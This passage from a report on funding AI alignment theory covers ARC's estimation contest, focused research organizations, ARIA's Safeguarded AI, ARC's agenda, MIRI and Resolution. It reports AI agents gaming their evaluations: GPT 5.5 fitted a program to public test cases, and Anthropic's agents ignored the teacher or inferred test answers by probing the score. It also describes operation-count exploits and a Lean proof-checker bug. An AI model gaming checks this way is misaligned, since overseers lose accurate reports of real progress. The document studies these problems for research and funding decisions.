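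ARC wasn't obliged to give every method an equal chance, and it had warned entrants that the networks would change. But it would have had no reason to choose networks that favoured formulas if it only wanted the best score on a particular kind of network. It couldn't simply ban sampling, because the judges would have needed to define which methods count as sampling, and many of the best entries mix sampling with formulas.

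### Gaming the operation count

The score depends on counting operations correctly. AIcrowd wrote a library called flopscope, which counts each operation that a program performs through it. ARC warned at the start that entrants could cheat, for example by changing the count in the computer's memory.

In Phase 1, entrants could also compute outside flopscope, and the grader counted each second of that time as 100 billion operations. This undercounted the work of any entrant who could compute faster than that. Even honest entrants had to plan around the rule. Bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, published with code, describes an entry that spent 0.17 seconds per network outside flopscope. That was less than 0.4% of its running time but 12% of its counted operations.

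An entrant called mliston found a bug that left additions uncounted in certain large calculations, which roughly doubled the budget. One of mliston's entries used it to reach a score of 86. The entrant then told the organizers, declared the score invalid and didn't select that entry for the final run. Another entrant had checked the count for the usual operations and found no errors, but the bug affected only an unusual case.

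Two other entries had public scores of about 1.5 and 0.1. Plain sampling would take about 40 million runs, some 600 times the budget, to reach an error of one billionth. In an analysis, one entrant ruled out every legitimate technique they considered. AIcrowd removed both entries when it rescored the leaderboard at the end of Phase 1. How the entries worked is still unexplained. They may have involved cheating, a mistake or something else.

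Entrants could also tune their programs to the 50 networks behind the public scores. Only about one in 500 random selections of networks would have been as easy. On the forum, one person pointed out a submission whose operation count was identical on every private network but varied on the public ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. Tuning shouldn't help in the final run, because the networks are new, but exploiting a bug in the operation count would still help, since that works on any network.

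In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all significant computing outside flopscope. It prohibited compiled code, parallel threads and any attempt to interfere with the counter, and allowed 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. It also cut the daily submission limit from 50 to 10, which makes it harder to learn about the public networks by trial and error. Automated checks run on every submission, AI agents help examine some suspicious ones, and people review any that remain unresolved. The organizers planned to fix further problems that participants had reported and rescore the affected submissions before teams chose their final entries.

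The organizers had already rescored everything once, after changing how the grader measured time, according to AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions*. A funder that chooses this kind of contest to avoid judging can still expect to do some of that work, because somebody has to keep the scoring program fair while hundreds of people look for mistakes in it.

### Why entrants kept their methods secret

A prize for the best score gives entrants a reason to hide how they got it. The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored higher than his own, and that almost none of those had a published explanation. Only about 20 of the 311 entrants published their findings, and some of those left parts out.

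The second phase made secrecy more valuable. Suppose an entrant has a 30% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize in Phase 2, and publishing her method after Phase 1 would lower it to 25% (the numbers are invented). Publishing would cost her $2,500 on average, and a 50% chance of a $2,000 award for helping the other entrants would make up only $1,000 of that. She could still compete for the algorithmic award without publishing, because the rules let her email her explanation to the organizers privately.

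Winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize to the next team. If ednacob wins Phase 1, for example, others will be able to study the entry. But this rule covers only a few teams, so a team that comes fourth with a different and perhaps more interesting idea can keep it secret. Code alone may also be hard to learn from.

Secrecy leads to duplicated work. If the first of the four teams that built the same set of directions had published it, the other three could have spent some of that time on something else. When entrants did share, others quickly built on their work. For example, pranay212 combined Team SOX's method with evenly spread directions and got the lowest error of any published entry, before the adjustment for computing. Keenanpepper released data on about half a million networks without needing a prize to do so, and several teams used it.

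A funder could reduce secrecy by paying for explanations at regular intervals. For example, it could divide $10,000 among the best methods published each month, and let entrants count a published method as their own when they claim a later prize. Judging would take more time. Publishing would also help rivals catch up, so an entrant with a very good chance of winning might still wait to publish.

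### From random networks to trained ones

ARC hopes to develop methods for estimating the average output of random networks, then adapt them to each step of training. Its researchers argue that a trained network still contains much of the same complexity as a random one, along with new structure, so they should learn to handle the random part first. If that is impossible, they would like to find out early and give up.

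Some entrants would rather have worked on trained networks. ARC's researchers replied that this would make a contest harder to design. An entrant who knew how the organizers trained the networks could train thousands of similar ones and fit a program to predict their outputs. That program might win without anyone learning how the networks work. AIcrowd's rules allow entrants to do the same with random networks, but keenanpepper's attempt scored three times worse than plain sampling.

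The most successful known methods may transfer badly because they rely on particular features of these networks. The shortcut with directions works only if doubling the input doubles the output. This fails if the network uses a smoother function than ReLU or adds a constant to each neuron, as many real networks do. Wu and colleagues found that their formulas gave similar results with GELU and tanh in place of ReLU. They tested this only on random networks, but the result suggests that their method depends less on ReLU than the best samplers do.

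A bigger problem is that the contest scores entries on averages, whereas Wu and colleagues are especially interested in rare outputs. A program that tries 66,048 directions will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion failure, however evenly it spreads them. The formulas that lost Phase 1 might be more useful here than the samplers that beat them. ARC could have scored entries on rare outputs instead, but finding the correct answers would have taken far more computing.

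The final run can't detect any of these problems, because its new networks are the same size as those in the corresponding phase and the organizers draw their weights at random in the same way. A funder could also run the best entries on a few lightly trained networks without announcing it beforehand. Entrants couldn't tune their programs to this test, and the funder would learn something about how well the programs transfer to trained networks, even if the results didn't affect the prizes.

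### How entrants used language models

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as long as they disclosed it. It wanted to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score, but wasn't sure it could learn anything general from entries written mostly by the models.

Nearly all the reports from the end of Phase 1 describe a person directing AI agents that ran most of the experiments. Bulzan's 82-page report describes an entry that used billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Bulzan never edited a line of code during the contest and wondered whether "orchestrator" was still the right word for the human's role.

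The agents sometimes optimized the score instead of solving the problem. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement and asked a second model to investigate. The second model found that the first, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, had fitted the program to the public test cases. The entrant then banned the agents from generating their own test cases for evaluation. An entrant who cared only about the leaderboard might have been less suspicious of the improvement.

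People can also misunderstand what their agents have built. Keenanpepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, ran about 90 experiments on an entry with an elaborate learned component. The component used 61% of the computing, but removing it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure. Another team recorded 396 findings, 113 of which corrected its own earlier conclusions. Those corrections are a good sign of honesty, but someone who read only the first version would have believed many false claims.

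Some improvements are unexplained even though their code is simple. Entrants found that multiplying a formula's predictions by about 0.992 cut its error to a third. Separate teams arrived at nearly the same number, but nobody has been able to derive it. ARC could use this constant now but would not know whether it would work on a trained network.

But ARC can learn from some of the work. Heraty's proof comes with a calculation that others can check, and Team Puffi showed that its formula's error nearly tripled without the new part. One entrant published 69 failed ideas, with the measurements that ruled them out. Someone who only wanted a high score would have had little reason to write any of this up. Whether people or AI systems wrote them, ARC will probably learn more from entries like these than from the winning code.

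### A method that didn't transfer

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in April 2026 and then tested whether the result worked on a real product. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one to judge which of two chat responses is better. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

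The score was the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's best possible accuracy that the training recovered. In an invented example, the weak teacher judges 60% of the pairs correctly and the student could reach 80% with perfect training. A student that reaches 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a total cost of about $18,000. In the example, these scores would mean judging about 65% and 79% of the pairs correctly.

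All of this work used small, publicly available models. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the improvement was only half a point and wasn't statistically significant. The method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on a set of mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on programming tasks. Anthropic said the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with. It had tried only one simple way of evaluating the production model, so the method may still be useful there.

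The agents also found ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Another worked out the test answers by changing its own answers and seeing how its score changed. Limiting submissions and doing a final run on new data make the second trick harder, which is one reason AIcrowd does both. Anthropic could not have learned from either safeguard that the method would fail on Claude Sonnet 4.

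Once a problem has a reliable score, a funder could run its own agents instead of holding a contest. Anthropic's $18,000 is little more than a third of the prize money in Phase 1. But in a contest, hundreds of people bring their own ideas and pay for their own computing. Variety matters because Anthropic's agents quickly settled on the same ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points. Contestants who ask the same few models for suggestions may provide less variety than their number implies, though. Bulzan suspected this was one reason so many entrants built similar programs.

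## Focused research organizations and whether theory fits them

A focused research organization (FRO) employs one team full time, usually for about five years, to build something that other researchers need but nobody could profitably sell. A contest instead gets hundreds of people to work on a problem for a few weeks or months each.

The idea of focused research organizations (FROs) comes from *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, a September 2020 memo to the next US administration by Rodriques and Marblestone. They argued that universities discourage teamwork by rewarding individual credit, while companies encourage teamwork but have little reason to produce public goods. They wanted the government to start 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion, each with its own chief executive, full-time staff and a single goal. They suggested that one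 programme manager, rather than a committee, should drive the choice of projects, so that a project could go ahead even if experts disagreed about whether it was feasible.

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps set up FROs, in 2021. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, it has since raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors. In 2022 Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a comment in *Nature*, made the case to scientists. Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* sets out its own criteria, and Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, reviewed the first four years in late 2025. The four descriptions mostly agree on size:

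| Description | Total budget | Lifetime | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020 | $25–75 million | 5–7 years | A start-up-like team |
| *Nature* comment, 2022 | $20–100 million | About 5 years | Scientists, engineers and executives |
| Convergent Research | At least $10 million from a main donor | About 5 years | 10–30, possibly more |
| Marblestone and Gamick, 2025 | $20–50 million | 3–7 years | 10–30 |

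An FRO also needs milestones, such as improving a measurement system's resolution tenfold or collecting a set amount of data. Both examples come from the opening of the *Nature* comment, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

### From a bottleneck to a product

The founders of a focused research organization start with a bottleneck, such as a missing tool or dataset that holds back a field. A university group may be too small to build it or unable to hire engineers at industry wages, and a start-up may have no way to charge for it. E11 Bio, for example, is trying to make it a hundred times cheaper to map the wiring of a brain. Marblestone and Gamick think there are perhaps 100 to 200 such bottlenecks across the sciences.

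Convergent Research first looks at a proposal of a few pages and asks experts about it. It doesn't fund FROs itself, so it then looks for an interested donor. If it finds one, the founders write a long technical plan that sets milestones and explains how other researchers would use the product. Once they have the money, they hire the team. Marblestone and Gamick now advise founders to get an executive coach and bring in managers with industry experience early, since few scientists learn in graduate school how to run a large project.

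The founders also plan how the FRO will end. Rodriques and Marblestone would allow a renewal only if the extension seemed likely to do as much good as the original funding. In its last years, the team hands its product to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company, or simply releases it. The staff then have to find other jobs, and the 2020 memo proposed helping them do so. Convergent Research expects the staff of a successful FRO to end up as the leading experts in the field it created.

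Convergent has changed its mind about milestones. Many early proposals copied DARPA, a US military research agency that writes exact intermediate goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that the right goals were hard to forecast years ahead. They now recommend a fixed long-term aim, intermediate goals that can change, and near-term plans that the team revises several times a year. They also recommend "go/no-go points", when the FRO checks whether the project's premise still holds and may decide to end the project.

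### The Lean FRO

The FRO closest to theory develops Lean, the language that OpenAI, ARC and others have used to check proofs by computer. In MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, Marblestone said that people wouldn't expect mathematics to have a large technological bottleneck, but that it turned out to need software engineering.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 and founded the Lean FRO with Sebastian Ullrich in July 2023. In its launch statement, the Lean FRO (2023) gave itself five years to make Lean handle large projects better, automate more of the proving, and become self-sustaining. In slides from 2026, de Moura put the deadline at August 2028, when the FRO should become a permanent Lean Foundation. The Lean FRO has named the foundations behind Linux and the programming language Rust as its models.

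The Lean FRO hired 11 people in its first year and had 20 by 2026. By then, according to de Moura, it had put out 25 releases of Lean and merged more than 7,500 changes into the main code. One of its larger products is `grind`, which fills in routine steps of a proof automatically. The FRO reports that people had installed Lean's main editing software more than 100,000 times by September 2025.

Other people have used Lean for much more famous results. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean can check. But the FRO delivers a tool, and nobody asked it to deliver these theorems. In *The Lean FRO Year 4 - Part 1 Roadmap*, for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO promises commands for rechecking proofs, a code formatter and an easier way to use Lean from Python. The team can schedule these because it knows roughly how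 to build them. Even Tau Ceti, an FRO project in which AI agents prove results that mathematicians have chosen, aims to enlarge a library and has no date for any particular theorem.

The FRO also started with a working product. Lean was ten years old, and its users had already built Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics. An FRO for alignment theory would start without a comparable product.

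Planning has become harder even for a focused research organization that builds a tool. In 2026 the Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too quickly. It also decided not to work on a debugger, which users often ask for, because AI agents were getting good at finding and fixing bugs.

Lean itself had a bug until July 2026. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), a malicious program could make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independently written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. A funder that pays a bounty as soon as Lean accepts a proof should therefore run several checkers, which the commands for rechecking proofs will make easier, and have somebody look for tricks.

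### Who pays for Lean

The Lean FRO began with philanthropic money from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports that Gerko, who runs the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in July 2025. Half went to the FRO and half to Mathlib.

Companies that use Lean have since begun donating. Harmonic, whose AI model uses Lean to check its answers, announced a $300,000 gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July 2026 Amazon, where de Moura also works, made the largest donation in the FRO's history, which implies more than Gerko's $5 million. Amazon uses Lean to verify, among other things, the policy language that keeps its customers' AI agents within set limits. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big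 on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, two Amazon executives said that people trust a proof more easily when they can inspect the tools behind it, which is a reason to have a nonprofit develop Lean in the open.

Lean and theorems are both public goods, but Lean needs constant maintenance, and companies that build products on it would suffer if the maintenance stopped. Few companies rely on an alignment theorem in this way, and a theorem doesn't need new releases. An FRO for theory would therefore probably depend on philanthropy until it closes.

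### Proposals for AI safety

Convergent Research's *Ecosystem* lists ten FROs and describes none of them as an AI safety project. The two it lists under artificial intelligence work on modeling the human mind and mapping brain circuits. Marblestone and Gamick say they are looking into what FROs could do about controlling AI systems, but don't propose a particular organization.

Convergent has also worked with ARIA, the British research agency, on an open call for FRO ideas in several areas, including mathematics for safe AI. The call drew nearly 100 applications, and five founding teams joined a six-month residency to develop their ideas. One idea was to use computer hardware to help govern AI, but nothing suggests that any of the teams planned to work on alignment theory. Convergent expected the collaboration to produce at least one new FRO in the UK.

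### The organization that ARIA didn't fund

ARIA came closer to founding a new organization for AI safety through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Its original aim was to get useful work out of powerful AI systems while requiring mathematical evidence that the work was safe. To balance a power grid, for example, people would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen. An AI system would then propose a way to control the grid, along with a proof that none of those things would happen in the model. A checker would block any proposal without a valid proof.

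The programme had three parts: the mathematical tools, the AI that would use them, and the applications. ARIA wanted a single nonprofit to take on the AI part. Its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) sought potential members of a founding team, and in June 2025 ARIA opened the main call for proposals, with £18 million for the winner (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). The organization would have closely resembled an FRO, although its staff would have done more machine learning than theory.

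ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the application deadline. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme and had earlier won one of ARC's retroactive ELK awards, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop. He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody, and one of them suggested stopping the competition immediately.

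*Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, confirmed that the agency had moved the £18 million elsewhere. ARIA expanded the mathematical tools instead and, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, now wants to demonstrate them mainly in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple, who remains an adviser.

ARIA lost little by stopping at this point because the organization had no staff yet, though the applicants lost the time they had put into their plans. If ARIA had picked a winner a year earlier, it would have had to choose between closing a new nonprofit and paying for work it no longer thought was needed. Any funder of an FRO takes this risk, because a five-year goal is only worth setting if nobody is likely to reach it more cheaply in the meantime. The risk is now considerable for formal mathematics. ARC, for example, had spent about a person-year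 on a conjecture before an OpenAI model disproved it.

### What a theory project would gain

Teammates have less reason to keep secrets from each other than rivals for a bounty do. If Ana and Ben from the earlier example both had salaries at the same FRO, Ben would lose nothing by telling Ana about his lemma.

An FRO could also build things that theorists need but have little reason to build alone. For example, testing a method of estimating rare failures on trained networks requires networks whose true failure rates are known. If a network fails once in a million runs, it takes about 100 million runs to measure that rate to within roughly 10%. A team of engineers could do this for thousands of networks and publish the results, along with software for comparing methods. This work would suit an FRO well because a university researcher might get only one paper out of a year of it, and no company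 could charge much for it.

An FRO's staff can also spend a year on work they can neither publish nor sell. For theorists, this could mean working out carefully why an approach fails, or turning a colleague's rough argument into something other people can use.

A purely theoretical project is probably too small to be an FRO. Ten theorists at $8,000 a month would cost $4.8 million over five years. At three times that pay, they would cost $14.4 million, still below the $20 million minimum in Marblestone and Gamick's range. A theory project needs a budget that large only if it also needs engineers and a lot of computing. Convergent Research also thinks that if a university lab can readily do a project, the lab should do it.

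### When the question changes

Two of the mistakes that Convergent Research often sees in proposals would be easy to make in alignment theory, and a proposal for an institute to "solve alignment" could include both. One is to hire 20 of the best researchers and let them follow their own ideas in the same building. The other is to attack the biggest problem in a field directly, when a less glamorous tool might do more for everyone working on it.

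Convergent lets an FRO change its strategy but not its goals. Suppose someone had founded an FRO in 2022 to solve ELK in the worst case by 2027. ARC, which is not an FRO, soon moved on to heuristic estimators and later to the matching sampling principle. An FRO whose staff learned the same lessons would have had to keep working on a question they no longer thought was the best one or abandon the goal its donors had funded.

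Rodriques and Marblestone want an FRO to share unexpected discoveries freely and leave other researchers to follow them up, so that the team isn't distracted. This makes sense for a team that still has a microscope to finish. In theoretical research, though, the unexpected discovery is often the most valuable result. When ARC gave up on estimators that never imply a negative variance, for instance, it had learned that it was asking for the wrong property, so it would have made no sense to leave that insight to others and carry on as planned.

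A theory team could avoid this conflict by choosing a vaguer goal, such as "understand neural networks well enough to predict their failures". Its researchers could then follow almost any promising idea, but donors couldn't tell whether the team was making progress. The team would also differ little from an ordinary research nonprofit, except that it would have a closing date.

### Milestones that decide whether to stop

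Funders can also use a milestone to decide whether to pay for the next stage, without having to predict how the project will succeed. For the tools part of its programme, ARIA planned to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams for 27 or 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after the first 12 months, according to its *Safeguarded AI TA1.2 and TA1.3 programme solicitation call*.

Such a decision might go as follows for a team that wants to extend ARC's estimator from random networks to trained ones. After a year, outside researchers give the team 100 small trained networks it has never seen, each with a known failure rate of about one in a million.

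- The project continues if the method's estimates are, on average, more accurate than those from sampling with the same amount of computation.
- It gets another six months if the method fails this test but the team can show what causes the errors and has corrected them in at least one trained network.
- Otherwise it stops. The team publishes what it tried, and the staff receive six months' pay while they look for other work.

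Writing these terms doesn't require knowing how to build the estimator. The team also can't meet them by proving easy theorems, as it could if the milestone were a number of papers.

Suppose the whole project would cost $10 million, including $2 million in the first year, and has a 20% chance of being workable (these numbers are invented). If the funder always pays for the full project, it spends an average of $50 million per success. Now suppose a workable project always passes the test after a year and an unworkable one passes a quarter of the time. If the funder continues only projects that pass, it continues 40% of them and spends an average of $5.2 million per project, or $26 million per success.

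The saving depends on how rarely the test stops a good project. If half of the workable projects also fail it, the funder pays $44 million per success, not much less than with no test at all. Workable theory projects may often fail the test, because a year without a result is weak evidence that a project won't succeed. The natural latents conjecture took about 16 months to go from a $500 bounty to a proof, and a review after 12 months would have found a flawed proof or none. The six-month extension in the example is meant for projects like this, but somebody has to judge whether the team's explanation of its errors is convincing.

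The staff shouldn't make that judgement alone, since their jobs depend on it. Convergent helps by sitting on the boards of FROs and holding teams to their most important milestones. It may also be harder to hire a theorist who could be out of work after a year, especially if she has to leave a university post, so severance pay could matter as much as salary.

A go/no-go point is less useful when the team has found a better question. The outside researchers would be testing an estimator that the team no longer believes in, and they would learn little about the new idea. The funder could let the team propose a new goal at each go/no-go point, but then it would be judging a grant application from people it already employs.

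A cheaper option is to find out whether the question is settled before founding an FRO. Marblestone and Gamick want funders to give a project just enough money to face its first difficulties and learn whether a full-sized FRO is practical. For a theory project, this could mean paying three people for a year to try the estimator on lightly trained networks, which would cost $288,000 at $8,000 per person per month. If the method works, the funder can hire the engineers. If the team finds a better question, it can switch, because nobody has yet promised a donor five years of work on the old one.

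## Nonprofit organizations devoted to alignment theory

Most alignment theory nonprofits are not strictly FROs, because they have no fixed end date or single product to deliver. ARC, for example, expects to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out. The new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, plans to produce safety definitions, impossibility results, new mechanisms and working demonstrations.

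A nonprofit devoted to alignment theory can drop a question as soon as it learns that the question was the wrong one. But because it and its donors didn't agree at the start on what it would deliver, the donors need another way to judge its progress.

### ARC's changes of goal

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week stay, ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC has changed its main goal twice.

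The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and hoped to make significant progress on it by the end of 2022. ARC found neither a solution nor a fundamental obstacle, and began to look for a precise way to explain why a model behaves as it does.

In the vault example, the model normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If a thief has put a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. Someone with a full explanation of the normal case could notice that the explanation no longer accounts for the prediction. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and it requires a mathematical theory of what an explanation is.

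Heuristic estimators, ARC's next goal, were supposed to provide that theory. In 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presented a diagram of ARC's plan, with arrows from each problem to the problems that its solution should help solve. Heuristic explanations were at the bottom, supporting the rest. In a comment on the post, Dmitry Vaintrob called heuristic arguments highly useful but wasn't convinced that any results justified basing such an ambitious plan on them.

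By then ARC had also learned, partly from its matrix bounty, that it had been seeking properties no fast estimator was likely to have. In 2025 it adopted the narrower goal of estimating a network's behavior better than random sampling does. The matching sampling principle is the general form of this goal. One ARC researcher wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since they first interned there in 2022.

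ARC still presents its current work as the most promising route to the agenda in the ELK report, so it can describe each change as a refinement, which may be fair. But a donor who gave money in early 2022 for work on truthful AI systems was supporting research on the average outputs of random networks three years later, and would have needed to follow a long argument to see the connection.

### What ARC is trying to build

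Michael Winer, a physicist at ARC, explained the current plan in June 2026 in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking only for himself. Researchers would watch a model during training and record new structure as it appears. They would give this information to an estimator that calculates the chance that the model causes a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that chance. The plan would not require the model to cause a catastrophe in testing.

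The plan needs four ingredients, and a fifth would help:

| Ingredient | State in June 2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Estimators that do at least as well as sampling | ARC has them for some computations, including random networks |
| A way to find structure in a trained network and pass it to the estimator | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot | ARC has done little concrete work but now has definite technical questions |
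| A mathematical measure of good behaviour | The most neglected part, which ARC won't be able to test for years |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold |

The last row is striking because anomaly detection was one of the main reasons to want a theory of explanations. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC could explain it either, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

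ARC wants to observe a network during training because the finished network might be too scrambled to understand, a concern it also raised when it judged the ELK proposals. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it does. Someone who saw the original program would still know how it worked.

For real inputs, ARC would use samples to learn about the world but not about the model. Suppose a network's input is a temperature that follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. A hundred readings give a good estimate of the average, and the estimator can then use the network's weights to calculate its average output. Winer thinks this is safe because nothing has optimized the weather to fool people, whereas training may have produced a model that fools them.

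People wouldn't be able to read the resulting explanations. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano discusses a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. No explanation would include a statement that the program isn't trying, but the estimated chance of winning would drop in those games. Similarly, people could estimate the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if they investigated it, which should rise when a model starts trying to take over. The method could still miss a takeover that no investigation would uncover, which is much the same problem ARC started with in 2021.

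### Whether the newer goal is easier to check

A funder can check progress on the sampling goal more easily than it could on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), because it can give an estimator and a sampler the same amount of computation and compare their errors. Nobody could show that an ELK proposal worked, only that the judges hadn't yet found a counterexample.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls its approach a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and writes that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. The approach depends on two claims. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the result, which he considers less than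 50% likely.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he guesses that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A funder can't do much to test these numbers, because ARC would have about a 90% chance of missing those goals even if the first estimate were right.

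A comparison with sampling also tests only the first row of Winer's table. ARC could beat sampling on every kind of random network and still be unable to use the structure of a trained one. One commenter argued that the fourth row is the real problem, because nothing inside a model determines which of its behaviours count as serving people well. For example, following an instruction exactly can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another.

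Christiano admits that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He wrote that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers, while the largest AI models have trillions of parameters.

Even for AlgZoo, a milestone whose networks are public and small, somebody has to decide what counts as an explanation. A commenter replied to Christiano that they had already worked out the AlgZoo models, and posted a summary by Anthropic's Fable, according to which their method calculates the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly, at about 95.3%. They kept the code private for fear of misuse but offered to show it to ARC, so a donor would have to ask ARC whether an outsider had reached its milestone.

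Christiano's condition for giving up on a method is more useful to a funder. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training. For example, if training a larger network takes 100 times as much computation, explaining it shouldn't take 10,000 times as much. A funder could measure this on a series of small networks before anyone tried the method on a large one.

### MIRI's retreat from theory

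MIRI worked on alignment theory for many years before ARC existed. It pioneered agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. In 2017 it also began a new line of research, and from 2018 it kept most of the results private by default, partly because it feared they might help others build dangerous systems. At the end of 2020 it reported that the new research had made only limited progress.

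In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments would have to stop the most advanced AI development to allow more time. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. According to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by autumn 2026 MIRI's Nate Soares was answering urgent questions from about six members of Congress in a single meeting.

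MIRI made a judgement about timing; it hadn't proved that its theoretical questions were unanswerable. Outsiders found the judgement hard to check because so much of the research was private. Christiano also expects very capable AI soon but draws a different conclusion. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, people will probably have months or years to find something else during a crisis, so he wants some of the thinking done beforehand. A 10% chance of success may be enough to justify ARC's budget even if MIRI is right to be pessimistic about the field as a whole.

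### The launch of Resolution

A much larger organization started in 2026. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced in *Sequent* on 10 June that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the nonprofit Timaeus were founding a new institute called Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend had just launched a company called Sequent.

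Timaeus applies singular learning theory to alignment. This mathematical theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Timaeus uses it to study how a network's behaviour develops during training and which moments in training matter most.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at UK AISI, leads Resolution. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. Daniel Murfet, the head of research at Timaeus, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The other founders are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and $100–150 million in initial funding, and planned to seek at least ten times that amount if the early work went well.

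Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI system, Resolution aims for "higher confidence" that it will behave well. AI companies mostly find problems and then fix them. Resolution's founders don't think this gives a principled reason to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also do so on long tasks in the outside world, where nobody can easily control what it does.

One way to get such a reason would be to understand deep learning better. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training is long enough and uses enough data. For example, researchers might try to prove this for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides who won.

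Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for them. It wants to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. The off-switch theorem has the same weakness because it assumes the owner is rational. These guarantees are useful only to the extent that the real system matches their assumptions, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

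### The case for one large organization

The founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to work, so they want to try many at once. Their list includes learning theory, debate, game theory and the heuristic arguments that ARC studies. If five approaches each had an independent 10% chance of success (the numbers are invented), the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 41%.

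But the approaches wouldn't be independent if they all relied on AI systems to speed up the research. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of working, each approach has a 20% chance of success if it does, and none succeeds if it doesn't. Each approach still has a 10% chance by itself, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 34%.

Putting the approaches in one organization could also help because a partial success in one might fill a gap in another. For example, the rules of a debate might make honesty the best strategy for both AI systems, but that doesn't help if ordinary training never finds that strategy. Game theorists can identify the strategy, and learning theorists can study whether training will reach it. Similarly, the founders think singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, while debate could help people decide which behaviour to encourage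 then.

Researchers in separate organizations could also have these conversations, but Resolution's founders worry that they would have them too rarely. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges, while people who work in the same building might have that many in a week.

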